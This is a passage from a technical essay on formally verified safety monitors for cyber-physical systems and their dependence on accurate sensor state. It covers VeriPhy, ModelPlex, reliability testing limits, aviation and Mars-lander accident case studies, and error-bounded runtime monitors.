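*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) is perhaps the strongest example of how small the rest of the trusted base can get. Its tools turn a safety proof about a model into machine code that the proof still covers. An earlier tool, ModelPlex, could already derive run-time checks from such a proof. But those checks use real-number arithmetic, which a computer can't execute without error (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019).

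The chain starts with a model of a robot that drives towards an obstacle at distance d. Its maximum speed is V, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. The controller may always stop, but it may drive only if d ≥ εV, so that the robot can't reach the obstacle before the next decision. The safety theorem is

d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means that a control decision followed by motion can repeat any number of times. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

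ModelPlex then derives two checks. The controller monitor accepts a new speed v⁺ if it is zero, or if d ≥ εV and v⁺ is between 0 and V. Otherwise the fallback stops the robot. The plant monitor tests whether the world is behaving like the model. If t⁺ seconds have passed since the decision, the newly sensed distance d⁺ must satisfy

d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺),

which leaves enough room for the rest of the cycle.

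Next, VeriPhy replaces each real number with a pair of 32-bit integers that enclose it. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown, and the program treats "unknown" as a failed check. Finally, the CakeML compiler translates the program into machine code. CakeML has its own proof that the machine code does what the source program does. Bohrer and colleagues also built a second, verified checker for the proofs from KeYmaera X, which reduces their dependence on that prover.

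Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small robot with a laser distance sensor, starting 75 cm from an obstacle and driving at up to 25 cm/s. One of the untrusted controllers was deliberately faulty and jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over at a distance of about 4.6 cm and stopped the robot about 2.6 cm from the obstacle. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. In simulation, large sensor disturbances triggered the plant monitor, but they note that no fallback can guarantee safety once all the physical assumptions fail.

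The paper's list of trusted components contains the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines), some translations between them, a parser, an arithmetic solver and the memory isolation of the untrusted controller. The list omits the sensors, but the final theorem still depends on them because it holds only if interaction with the outside world is "sound".

For sensing, this means a function must return exactly the values in a record that represents the real world. On the robot, a Python driver outside the verified chain implements this function. The proof about the compiled program gives each sensed value an interval of zero width, so it treats sensing as exact. The sensor can be wrong by 3 cm and detects an obstacle about 94% of the time. Bohrer and colleagues left a safety margin of about 3 cm for errors in sensing and actuation, and note that wider intervals could in principle represent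 sensor uncertainty.

The theorem also requires the motors to carry out the command. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the real robot rolls on for about 2.5 cm, so Bohrer and colleagues included this distance in the sensed value.

Suppose the sensor always reads 10 cm too far. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, the controller may keep driving until the reading falls below 5.5 cm. The robot hits the obstacle when the reading is still 10 cm, and neither monitor raises an alarm. VeriPhy rules out many other causes for this collision, including rounding errors and compiler bugs. Its theorem also states the condition that failed.

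### Signed readings

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that someone could hack a video camera and alter its stream. They would like very high confidence in a physical state "attested to by cryptographic signatures and checkable proofs".

A sensor that signs its readings contains a secret key. It computes a signature from the key and the reading, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes 40 m to 45 m on the bus, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the reading has not changed since it was signed and, provided that nobody has stolen the key, that it came from the sensor. The signed message also needs a time or a counter, or an attacker could send an old reading again.

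A valid signature on a distance reading does not show that the distance is correct. If the laser passes through glass and returns from the bricks behind it, the sensor will sign the wrong distance. Signing protects a reading only after the device signs it, so it can reveal a flipped bit on the bus but not a bad mounting or the wrong tyres. If only the estimator signs its output, the path from the sensor to the estimator is also unprotected.

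One application that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest is "geofenced AI", hardware that uses a GPS module to measure its location and operates only in permitted places. They write that this "could provably guarantee non-proliferation". But a GPS module calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals, and a transmitter that imitates the satellites can make it calculate the wrong position. Even a tamper-proof module that runs verified software and signs its output could therefore report a permitted location when it is in a forbidden one.

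### Three billion hours

Neither a proof about the software nor a signature establishes the accuracy premise, so engineers need evidence from the physical world. The obvious kind is testing, and the amount needed depends on the failure rate they have to demonstrate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

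Suppose that the accuracy premise has to be this reliable, and count every time the true state leaves the error bound as a failure. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, the test has to be so long that a system with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.05, so t = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

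That is three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one car driving continuously. A million cars driving an hour a day would need eight years, and the earlier hours might no longer count if the manufacturer changed the sensor or the estimator in the meantime.

The same formula applies to an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. An autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without intervention, so its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. A vehicle with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of doing this, so the confidence is only 63%. Reaching 95% would take three million such miles.

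Butler and Finelli drew the conclusion for software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission and calculated that 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years to produce one expected failure. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't make this kind of testing practical. They extrapolated from data on six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that kept each program from meeting this target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

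Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what someone should believe after a test with no failures. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should give the system a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure is therefore very little evidence that the system will run for a billion more without one.

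The premise that the state estimate is accurate is even harder to test than a program, because a tester can't recognise a failure without knowing the true state. Hours of testing count as evidence only if a more accurate, independent instrument also measures the distance. This is practical on a test track, but an estimator with no failures there may still fail on a city street in fog.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but warn that the trustworthiness of the test equipment then limits confidence in the results. This limit is serious for sensors because a simulator generates both the distance to the wall and the sensor's reading, so even a billion simulated hours test the estimator only against someone's model of the sensor.

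A better reply is that most breaches of the error bound are harmless. If only one in a thousand leads to a collision, a rate of 10⁻⁶ breaches per hour is low enough, and three million hours without a breach can demonstrate it. A fleet of 1,000 test cars could complete those in 3,000 hours each. But the figure of one in a thousand also needs evidence, and it depends on the controller. A cautious controller rarely brings the car close enough to a wall for an error of a few metres to matter, whereas one that drives as fast as the gate allows often does.

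### Redundancy and physical analysis

Engineers can also build a system with a very low failure rate from several components with modest failure rates, which testing can measure. In Butler and Finelli's example, three programs vote, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, two or more programs are wrong together about three times in 10¹² runs, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour at one run per second. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour, a million times higher.

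*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions the same calculation for object detection with laser, camera and radar. If two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Under this assumption, a few hundred thousand hours of testing could replace billions.

But testing can't establish that failures are independent at these rates. Butler and Finelli imagine components that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence would imply about 10⁻¹⁰ joint failures per hour. Suppose the actual rate is 10⁻⁷. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers would then underestimate the failure rate by a factor of several hundred. Low-reliability systems are easier to study. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together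 much more often than independence predicts.

Littlewood and Strigini give one reason why this happens even when the designs have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Fog can be a hard input for sensors. Suppose there is fog 1% of the time, and two sensors each miss the wall half the time in fog but only once in 10,000 attempts otherwise. Each sensor then misses the wall about 0.51% of the time overall. Multiplying the two rates gives about 26 joint misses in a million attempts, but the actual figure is about 2,500, nearly all in fog.

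Voting among redundant sensors has the same weakness. It protects well against one broken sensor, but not against an error that most of the sensors share. Goodloe describes a system with redundant sensors whose monitors exchanged readings and took a majority vote, so it could tolerate one sensor whose message different computers interpreted differently. The researchers tested it with deliberate faults and in flight.

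Physical analysis can also support some of the assumptions that have to be trusted. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that hardware components break down independently if they have separate housings, separate power supplies and enough shielding, although nobody can prove or test this independence. Engineers can also design a part to withstand more stress than it will meet. Littlewood and Strigini note that this relies on identifiable stresses and on behaviour that changes continuously with them, and that software usually meets neither condition.

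Engineers can measure how the timer in a laser sensor drifts with temperature, find the worst drift in the permitted range and convert it to a distance error at 15 cm per nanosecond, all without a billion hours of driving. This analysis bounds only the causes of error that the engineers have thought of. Temperature tests won't reveal, for example, that the laser passes through glass.

### Sensors in proposals for AI

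Tegmark and Omohundro include "provably valid sensors" in a list of unsolved challenge problems, along with a formal framework for quantifying and increasing the reliability of sensor information. They also suggest checking redundant sensors for consistency. This is a fair description of the problem, but relying on sensors is in tension with their main argument. They write that evidence is easy to manufacture or manipulate in an adversarial setting, and that only mathematical proof is absolutely trustworthy. A sensor reading is evidence, so a gate that depends on one is open to the manipulation they want to avoid.

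*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that testing always relies on strong assumptions, such as that test conditions resemble those in use, and that stronger guarantees therefore need a world model. But the part of the world model that describes a sensor's errors has to come from tests and physical analysis. The guarantee can allow for uncertainty by using a probability or a set of possible models. This improves on a single exact model, but the probability or set also needs support from tests and physical analysis.

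More recent work is more explicit about this, including Ciliberto and colleagues' fidelity assumption. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) write that safety conclusions should remain conditional on assumptions, including those about state estimation and uncertainty bounds. In their proposal, a world model passes its predictions, its uncertainty and any unsupported premises to a safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects the action. Run-time checks test whether the observations are fresh enough, the model applies and a fallback is feasible. If the evidence is insufficient, the machine can gather more, wait or abandon the action. Ma and colleagues also recognise that better-calibrated probabilities can't reveal a hazard that the model doesn't represent.

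## Have working safeguards caused harm because their state was wrong?

In the four cases below, an automatic rule worked as specified but acted on a false state estimate, and harm followed. The accidents killed 348 people, 346 of them in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

As far as anyone has reported, none of these systems had a machine-checked proof of the kind discussed so far, so they aren't examples of such a proof failing. But we can still ask whether a proof of the control logic would have passed if it took the state estimate as given. Several of the systems also had design faults, and in one case the investigators mainly blamed the crew. Accidents also don't show how often safeguards succeed, because a stall that a computer prevents rarely leads to an investigation.

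### Lufthansa 2904, Warsaw, 1993

Ground spoilers and thrust reversers help airliners slow down after landing. The spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, while the reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Either can cause a crash if it deploys in flight, so the Airbus A320's computers keep both locked until the aircraft has landed.

No sensor directly measures whether an aircraft has landed. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers could extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override these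 rules.

On 14 September 1993, flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. Other pilots had reported sudden changes in the wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, at 170 knots. The left landing gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m.

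The spoilers then opened within about two seconds and the reversers reached full power within five, but too little runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m further on. One pilot and one passenger died, and 51 people suffered serious injuries.

Without the nine-second delay, the aircraft might have stopped on the runway, but only narrowly. Once it was braking, it decelerated at an average of about 2.1 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 170 knots takes about 1,820 m, and 2,030 m of runway remained when the right wheels touched down. The aircraft would have used some of that margin of about 210 m while the spoilers and reversers deployed.

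The Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and said the aircraft's design also contributed. The crew landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although they could still have broken off the landing. They were also wrong about the state, because the tower's wind data were out of date and the bounce of the right wheels made them think both main landing gear legs had touched down.

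A proof that the spoilers and reversers never deploy in flight would have succeeded, and its conclusion would have been true of the actual aircraft. The harm came from failing to meet a different requirement, that these devices work on the ground. A proof of that requirement would also have succeeded if it defined "on the ground" by the computer's two conditions.

The left leg was carrying less than 6,300 kg, as the sensors indicated, so a bound on sensor error would not have helped. The false premise was what Jackson and Zave call a domain assumption, that an aircraft on the runway either compresses both legs or spins the wheels on both.

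Other instruments did indicate a landing. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read zero when the right wheels touched, and the nose wheel was down three seconds later. A rule that used this evidence could have released the spoilers about six seconds earlier. But each alternative condition added to the rule could also be met by mistake in the air. The Commission recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override. This would probably have worked in Warsaw, where the crew were already trying to brake, but it would also let a crew override the safeguard by mistake while still in the air.

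### Qantas 72, 2008

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The flight control computers of the Airbus A330 therefore push the nose down when they calculate a dangerously high angle.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet with an angle of attack of about 2°. Its computers calculated it as 26° and put the aircraft into a dive. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

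The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated and reported in *In-flight upset* (2011) that one of the three units that supply the angle of attack had begun to send brief false values. The unit's processor was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another, and the unit marked the false values as valid.

The flight control computers checked for such errors. They normally used the average of the readings from units 1 and 2. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.

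The weakness was that when the 1.2-second period ended, the computers accepted the next average of units 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median. On flight 72, a short spike started the period, and another spike was present when it ended. The false reading was 50.6° and the correct one 2.3°, so the average was (50.6 + 2.3)/2 ≈ 26°.

Using the median would have prevented this. If at least two of three readings are within e of the true value, the median is too, because it either is one of those readings or lies between them. For readings of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3°, the median is 2.3°.

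Airbus used the median for most other quantities. But sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, so when the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong too. A problem of this kind occurred on a test flight in December 1991. Airbus's solution, which included the 1.2-second rule, fixed this shared error but made the system vulnerable to an error in a single sensor.

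A proof of the control logic would have succeeded, since pushing the nose down is the right response to an angle of attack of 26°. The development process was already fairly formal. Airbus wrote the functional requirements in a graphical language with formally defined symbols, so it could generate much of the software automatically. Its engineers had also identified the hazard of a dive that the crew could not counteract. The only cause they found was a simultaneous failure of two units, which they calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

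Trying to prove the system safe with the estimator included could have exposed the problem. The proof would have required showing that the calculated angle stays within a stated error bound whenever two units are accurate, whatever the third outputs. This is false for the A330's algorithm, and the two spikes are a counterexample.

The word "anything" matters because the stated requirement was narrower. It required acceptable aircraft behaviour if one value "ran away", or steadily rose or fell, and the algorithm could handle that. The ATSB doubts that a broader requirement would necessarily have led to more analysis or testing. This is plausible for testing, because someone has to think of a pattern before they can test it, but a proof of the broader requirement would have to cover every pattern, including those nobody had thought of.

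Simpler checks could also have helped. The ATSB mentions limits on each reading's range and rate of change, and a comparison with the aircraft's pitch. An aircraft flying level with its nose slightly raised can't have an angle of attack of 50°. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second rule and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate.

Duplicating the computers did not solve the problem. Each flight control computer had two channels that checked each other's calculations, but both used the false readings. The channels sampled the readings at slightly different times, so they eventually disagreed, and another computer took over the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch. That second computer was controlling the elevators when the second dive began.

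This case also has the best evidence of how often the safeguard worked. The ATSB found no other dive of this kind in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The same unit had produced spikes for half an hour in 2006 without any reported effect on the flight path. The observed rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour was acceptable under the certification guidance for a hazard of this severity.

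### Schiaparelli, 2016

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. Its software released the parachute once the computed altitude was below a calculated limit. It switched off the thrusters once the lander's energy, calculated from that altitude and the vertical speed, was low enough. These rules should have kept the lander from releasing its parachute too early or switching off its thrusters too high.

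*EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a report on the official inquiry, describes how the altitude came to be wrong. The lander tracked its orientation by adding up the rotation rates from an inertial measurement unit. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung faster than the unit could measure, and the unit set a flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

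The engineers believed that the flag would stay up for 15 milliseconds. It stayed up for about one second, according to a European Space Agency (ESA) statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). By then the orientation computed by the software was wrong by about 165°, which made the lander appear nearly upside down. The error grows in proportion to the time the flag is up, so 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of only 2° or 3°. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded in that case.

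The radar altimeter worked correctly. To get the altitude h from the radar's distance r to the ground, the software corrected for the lander's tilt θ:

h = r cos θ.

Multiplying a correct distance of 3.7 km by the cosine of 165°, about −0.97, gives an altitude of about −3.6 km, which is below the ground.

The software detected a conflict between the radar and the inertial measurements. But after the check had failed for more than five seconds, the software used the radar data anyway, because the lander could not land without them. The designers had considered only faults in the radar, so the software kept combining a correct distance with a wrong orientation.

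The Schiaparelli lander released its parachute almost immediately. Its thrusters came on two seconds later and shut down after three seconds instead of the expected 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground 34 seconds later at about 150 m/s (540 km/h). Nobody was on board, but ESA lost the lander.

A proof that the software releases the parachute only below the altitude limit would have held, because the estimated altitude of −3.6 km is below any such limit. Writing the proof might still have helped, because a model of a descent would normally assume that the altitude is not negative, as the model of VeriPhy's robot does for the distance to the obstacle. A gate that checked this assumption during the landing would have rejected the state estimate.

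Tolker-Nielsen recommends checks of this sort, such as checking that the altitude is not negative and has not changed from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. The radar echoes also contradicted the computed orientation, since a radar pointing at the sky would not receive echoes from the ground.

An error bound that widened while the flag was set could also have worked. The unit's readings then showed only that the lander was turning at least as fast as the maximum rate the unit could measure. After a second, the software had little basis for ruling out any orientation.

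To land safely, the lander would have had to reject the state and calculate its orientation another way, because it couldn't stop falling and wait for better data. Tolker-Nielsen suggests that the radar could have supplied its orientation for two of the three axes, and that the lander could perhaps have landed softly even after the error.

ESA's preflight simulations missed the danger because their parachute model left out some of the forces that occur at supersonic speed. NASA later ran more detailed simulations, and a significant number of them produced rotation rates above the unit's limit. This illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's warning that confidence in simulated tests is limited by the quality of the simulator.

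### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which affect its handling in some rare flight conditions. Albright (2019) explains in a case study for pilots that Boeing relied on a system called MCAS to counter this effect. MCAS pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

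A Lion Air 737 MAX received a replacement sensor the day before its last flight. The installation left the sensor with an undetected bias of 21°, according to Keneally (2019) in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*. On 29 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false readings. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on false data from one sensor, and the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 157 people.

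Indonesia's investigators found that relying on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable to false readings, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They also criticised Boeing's assumption, which followed official guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer and did not understand what was happening. Boeing had classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating depended partly on how quickly pilots would respond, so the safety case relied on unverified assumptions about both the pilots and the sensor.

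A proof that MCAS pushes the nose down only when the angle of attack is too high would have succeeded if it used the sensor's reading as the true angle. Adding a bound on the sensor's error would have helped little. A bound taken from the sensor's data sheet would not have covered a bias of 21°. A bound large enough to cover it would have been wider than the gap between normal flight and a stall, so no reading could have established that the aircraft needed MCAS.

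Some plausibility checks would also have failed. A limit on sudden changes can catch the spikes on Qantas 72 but not a constant bias. In the Lion Air case, comparing the two sensors would have revealed the problem, since they disagreed by about 21°.

Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can switch off whenever they disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Boeing's redesign, which regulators required before the MAX could return to service, adds this shutoff and also limits how often MCAS can act.

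### Which remedy would have caught which error?

A proof over the state estimate would have passed in every case. The other remedies differ.

| Accident | Computed state | Actual state | Error bound | Plausibility check | Another sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa 2904 | Not landed | Rolling on right and nose wheels | No, the readings were correct | Possibly, using height and nose wheel | On board, but not used in the rule |
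| Qantas 72 | Angle of attack of 26° | About 2° | Yes, if one unit may output anything | Yes, a limit on range or rate of change | On board; the median would have been correct |
| Schiaparelli | Below ground | 3.7 km above ground | Yes, if it widened during saturation | Yes, altitude cannot be negative | On board, but the software overrode the conflict |
| Lion Air 610 | Angle of attack 21° too high | Normal angle | Only one too wide to be useful | Not a limit on sudden changes | On board; a comparison would have revealed the error |

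All four machines already had an instrument whose readings contradicted the false state, which suggests that better use of existing sensors could prevent some accidents at little cost. But it's much easier to tell which instrument to trust after an accident. Every additional check can also raise false alarms or introduce new faults. For example, the algorithm that put Qantas 72 into a dive was a check on the sensors.

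The right response to conflicting data also depends on the machine. MCAS can switch off, and the A330 can ignore one unit and use the other two. Schiaparelli had to keep landing, so it needed a backup way to calculate its orientation. The A320 in Warsaw had no safe default, because opening the spoilers in the air can cause a crash, and so can keeping them closed on a short, wet runway.

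## Can a monitor that sees only measurements prove something about the true state?

A controller's software can compare each reading with the next, even though it has no access to the true values. Such a check could have caught the impossible drop in Schiaparelli's computed altitude. With the right proof, it can also establish that the true state satisfies the invariant, as long as each sensor's error stays within a known bound.

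The method grew out of ModelPlex, a tool that derives run-time checks from safety proofs. A safety proof covers a machine only while the machine behaves like its model. To check this, Mitsch and Platzer (*ModelPlex*, 2016, extended from their 2014 conference paper) derive a formula that a computer can evaluate in every control cycle. If the formula is true, the machine's latest behaviour fits the model, and the proof applies to it.

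### All runs and some run

ModelPlex uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for models that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In a model α of one control cycle, the controller chooses a command and the plant then moves for a while. The controller usually has several permitted choices, so α has many possible runs. As in VeriPhy's theorem, [α]P means that P is true after every run of α. The formula ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run.

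Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank that must not overflow. The water level is x, the maximum is m, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. The controller may choose any net inflow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε, and the level then changes at the rate f. If a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and ε is 2 seconds, the controller may add at most 0.5 litres per second. The safety proof shows that the level stays between 0 and m in every run, however many times the cycle repeats.

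Monitoring requires the other kind of statement. The computer has the previous level x, the current level x⁺, the chosen inflow f and the elapsed time t. It has to determine whether some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. For the tank, this reduces to checking that the inflow was permitted, that t is at most ε, that neither level is negative, and that

x⁺ = x + f·t.

If the inflow is 0.5 litres per second, the level should rise from 9 to 9.5 litres in one second. If the sensor reads 9.8 litres, no run of the model matches the reading, so the monitor raises an alarm while there is still room in the tank.

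A monitor that checks the safety condition itself, whether x is above m, raises the alarm only after water has spilled. Checking the invariant is also too late, because once the invariant is false, the proof no longer shows that any controller can keep the system safe.

Mitsch and Platzer call the check on the last two states a model monitor. In VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues use such a monitor to check whether the physical environment matches the model. The controller monitor corresponds to the gate in the car example. A prediction monitor checks whether a limited departure from the model during the next cycle could break the invariant.

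*Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021), a patent on the method, describes a simulation in which checking the controller's commands isn't enough to keep the tank safe. Four seconds in, the controller requests too much inflow, and the controller monitor blocks the command. Between 12 and 14 seconds, extra water that isn't in the model flows in. The controller monitor misses this because it checks only commands, but the model monitor detects it at the next cycle. The fallback then drains the tank in time because the disturbance was small. If a machine could depart from its model by any amount between two samples, no monitor could guarantee its safety.

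The tank's formula also requires the new level to equal the predicted one exactly. With a real sensor, tiny errors would trigger the fallback in almost every cycle.

### Every true state offline, some true state online

In 2018 the same two researchers extended ModelPlex to sensors whose readings can be wrong by up to a known amount Δ. Let y be the true value of a quantity and ŷ the reading, so |y − ŷ| ≤ Δ. In each cycle of the extended model, the controller chooses a command using only ŷ, the plant moves for ε seconds, and the sensor takes a new reading within Δ of the new true value.

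The monitor can no longer check whether the true values fit the model, because it doesn't have them. The extension splits the work between a proof that engineers complete in advance and a check that the computer runs in every cycle.

The proof covers every true value consistent with the reading. Engineers must prove that if the invariant J holds for all values within Δ of the current reading, then after every run of the model it holds for all values within Δ of the next reading. A model whose controller meets this condition is called contraction-safe.

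The run-time check needs only one true value that works. It passes if there is some y within Δ of the old reading and some y⁺ within Δ of the new reading such that a run of the model leads from y to y⁺. Suppose the model predicts that the quantity changes by c during the cycle. The check then simplifies to

|ŷ⁺ − ŷ − c| ≤ 2Δ,

because each of the two readings can be off by Δ. The true values have dropped out of the formula, so a computer can evaluate it.

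Theorem 4 of the extension combines the two parts. It assumes that the model is contraction-safe, that J holds at the start for every value within Δ of the first reading, and that nothing changes except the quantities that change in the model. It also assumes that the sensors are "non-faulty", meaning that their error never exceeds Δ. Under these assumptions, if the check passes for two successive readings, J holds for the true state at the second reading.

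Since the check passed, some run of the model leads from a value near the old reading to a value near the new one. J holds for every value near the old reading, including the one where this run starts. Contraction safety therefore implies that J holds for every value within Δ of the new reading. The sensor is non-faulty, so the actual value is within that range and J holds for it.

The monitor does not have to find the actual value, and the run it finds may start and end at values that the machine never had. This run only carries the statement about every nearby value from one reading to the next. The last step uses the assumption about the sensor to connect that statement to the physical world.

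The method depends on using "every" in the offline proof and "some" in the run-time check. If the offline proof covered only some value near the reading, it would permit commands that are safe only when the sensor's error is harmless. If the run-time check required every value near the old reading to lead to a value near the new one, ordinary noise would make it fail. For example, suppose a car moves 2 m between readings of 45 m and 43.5 m, and errors can reach 1 m. These readings are normal, but a car that started at 44 m would now be at 42 m, 1.5 m from the second reading, so the stricter check would fail.

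The offline proof and the run-time check are both needed. The proof applies to the model, and nobody would know whether the machine had stopped behaving like the model without the check. The check alone shows only that the readings are plausible, which they can be even when a car is about to hit a wall.

### The car with an error bound

Suppose the car's distance reading can be wrong by 1 m and its speed reading by 0.5 m/s. When the readings are 20 m/s and d̂, the worst case is a speed of 20.5 m/s and a distance of d̂ − 1. The condition for accelerating through one more cycle becomes

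d̂ − 1 ≥ 20.5 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² + (20.5 + 0.2)²/10 = 2.06 + 42.85 = 44.91 m.

The distance reading must therefore be at least 45.9 m, up from 42.8 m when the gate treated the readings as exact. The distance error adds 1 m and the speed error adds 2.1 m.

If the gate accepts a reading of 46 m, the model monitor checks the next one. The true distance was between 45 m and 47 m, and the car covered between 1.96 m and 2.06 m. The next reading should therefore be between 41.9 m and 46.0 m, so a reading of 50 m would trigger the fallback.

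With the stricter gate, the true state still satisfies the invariant after the cycle. But contraction safety also requires J to hold for every value near the next reading, and that reading may be wrong in the other direction.

For example, a car is standing 0.5 m short of a line it must not cross. The first reading is 1.2 m, so the true distance is between 0.2 m and 2.2 m, and the car is certainly behind the line. The second reading is 0.4 m, which by itself allows anything from −0.6 m to 1.4 m. The negative values would put the car over the line, although it hasn't moved and both readings are within the error bound. A controller that uses only the latest reading can't satisfy the condition by keeping the car still.

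The 2018 extension addresses the forgetting but leaves the design of contraction-safe controllers to other research, such as work on barrier functions, which limit how fast a machine may approach the edge of its safe set.

### Drift

The pairwise check compares each reading only with the one before it. Successive readings may differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ, and the next comparison starts afresh. After n steps the readings can be 2Δn away from what the model predicted at the start. The true value can differ from the reading by another Δ at the beginning and another Δ at the end, so the total possible deviation is

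2Δn + 2Δ = 2Δ(n + 1).

For the car, with Δ = 1 m and ten cycles per second, this is 22 m after one second. A controller that relied on pairwise checks would need at least that much clearance and would soon be unable to move.

The extension illustrates this with an aircraft that avoids an intruder by flying straight on or turning. Its choice depends on the intruder's speed, which the model treats as constant and the sensor measures to within Δ = 0.1. The true speed is 0.5 at first. The readings scatter around it, with two successive ones at opposite ends of the permitted range, and the monitor correctly accepts them all. The speed then drifts away from 0.5 over two time steps, which the monitor also accepts. It raises the alarm one step later, when a single change exceeds 2Δ = 0.2.

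The remedy is a rolling estimator, which keeps a range for the true value instead of starting again at each reading. The range doesn't require a list of old readings. It consists of a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the difference between the true speed and the latest reading. When a new reading ŷ replaces the old reading ŷ₀, the estimator updates the old limits l₀ and u₀ as follows:

l = max(−Δ, ŷ₀ − ŷ + l₀)
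u = min(Δ, ŷ₀ − ŷ + u₀)

The estimator keeps only the speeds consistent with both the new reading and everything before it. For a quantity that changes, such as the distance to a wall, it also adds the change the model predicts.

Suppose the sensor gives four readings of the intruder's speed.

| Reading | Range from this reading alone | Range from all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
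| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | None |

Successive readings never differ by more than 0.1, so the pairwise check accepts all four. The rolling estimator has no possible speed left after the fourth reading, because no constant speed is within 0.1 of both 0.45 and 0.70.

Theorem 5 gives the same guarantee as Theorem 4 for a monitor with a rolling estimator. The controller has to be contraction-safe only for the estimated range, which is never wider than the range from a single reading. The estimator must also be "non-diverging", meaning the range never gets wider from one step to the next. In practice the range usually gets narrower, because readings scatter and each one can rule out some values.

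Using earlier readings also solves the problem of the standing car. The first reading put the distance between 0.2 m and 2.2 m, and the second put it below 1.4 m. Together they show that the distance is between 0.2 m and 1.4 m, so the car must be behind the line.

### Five case studies

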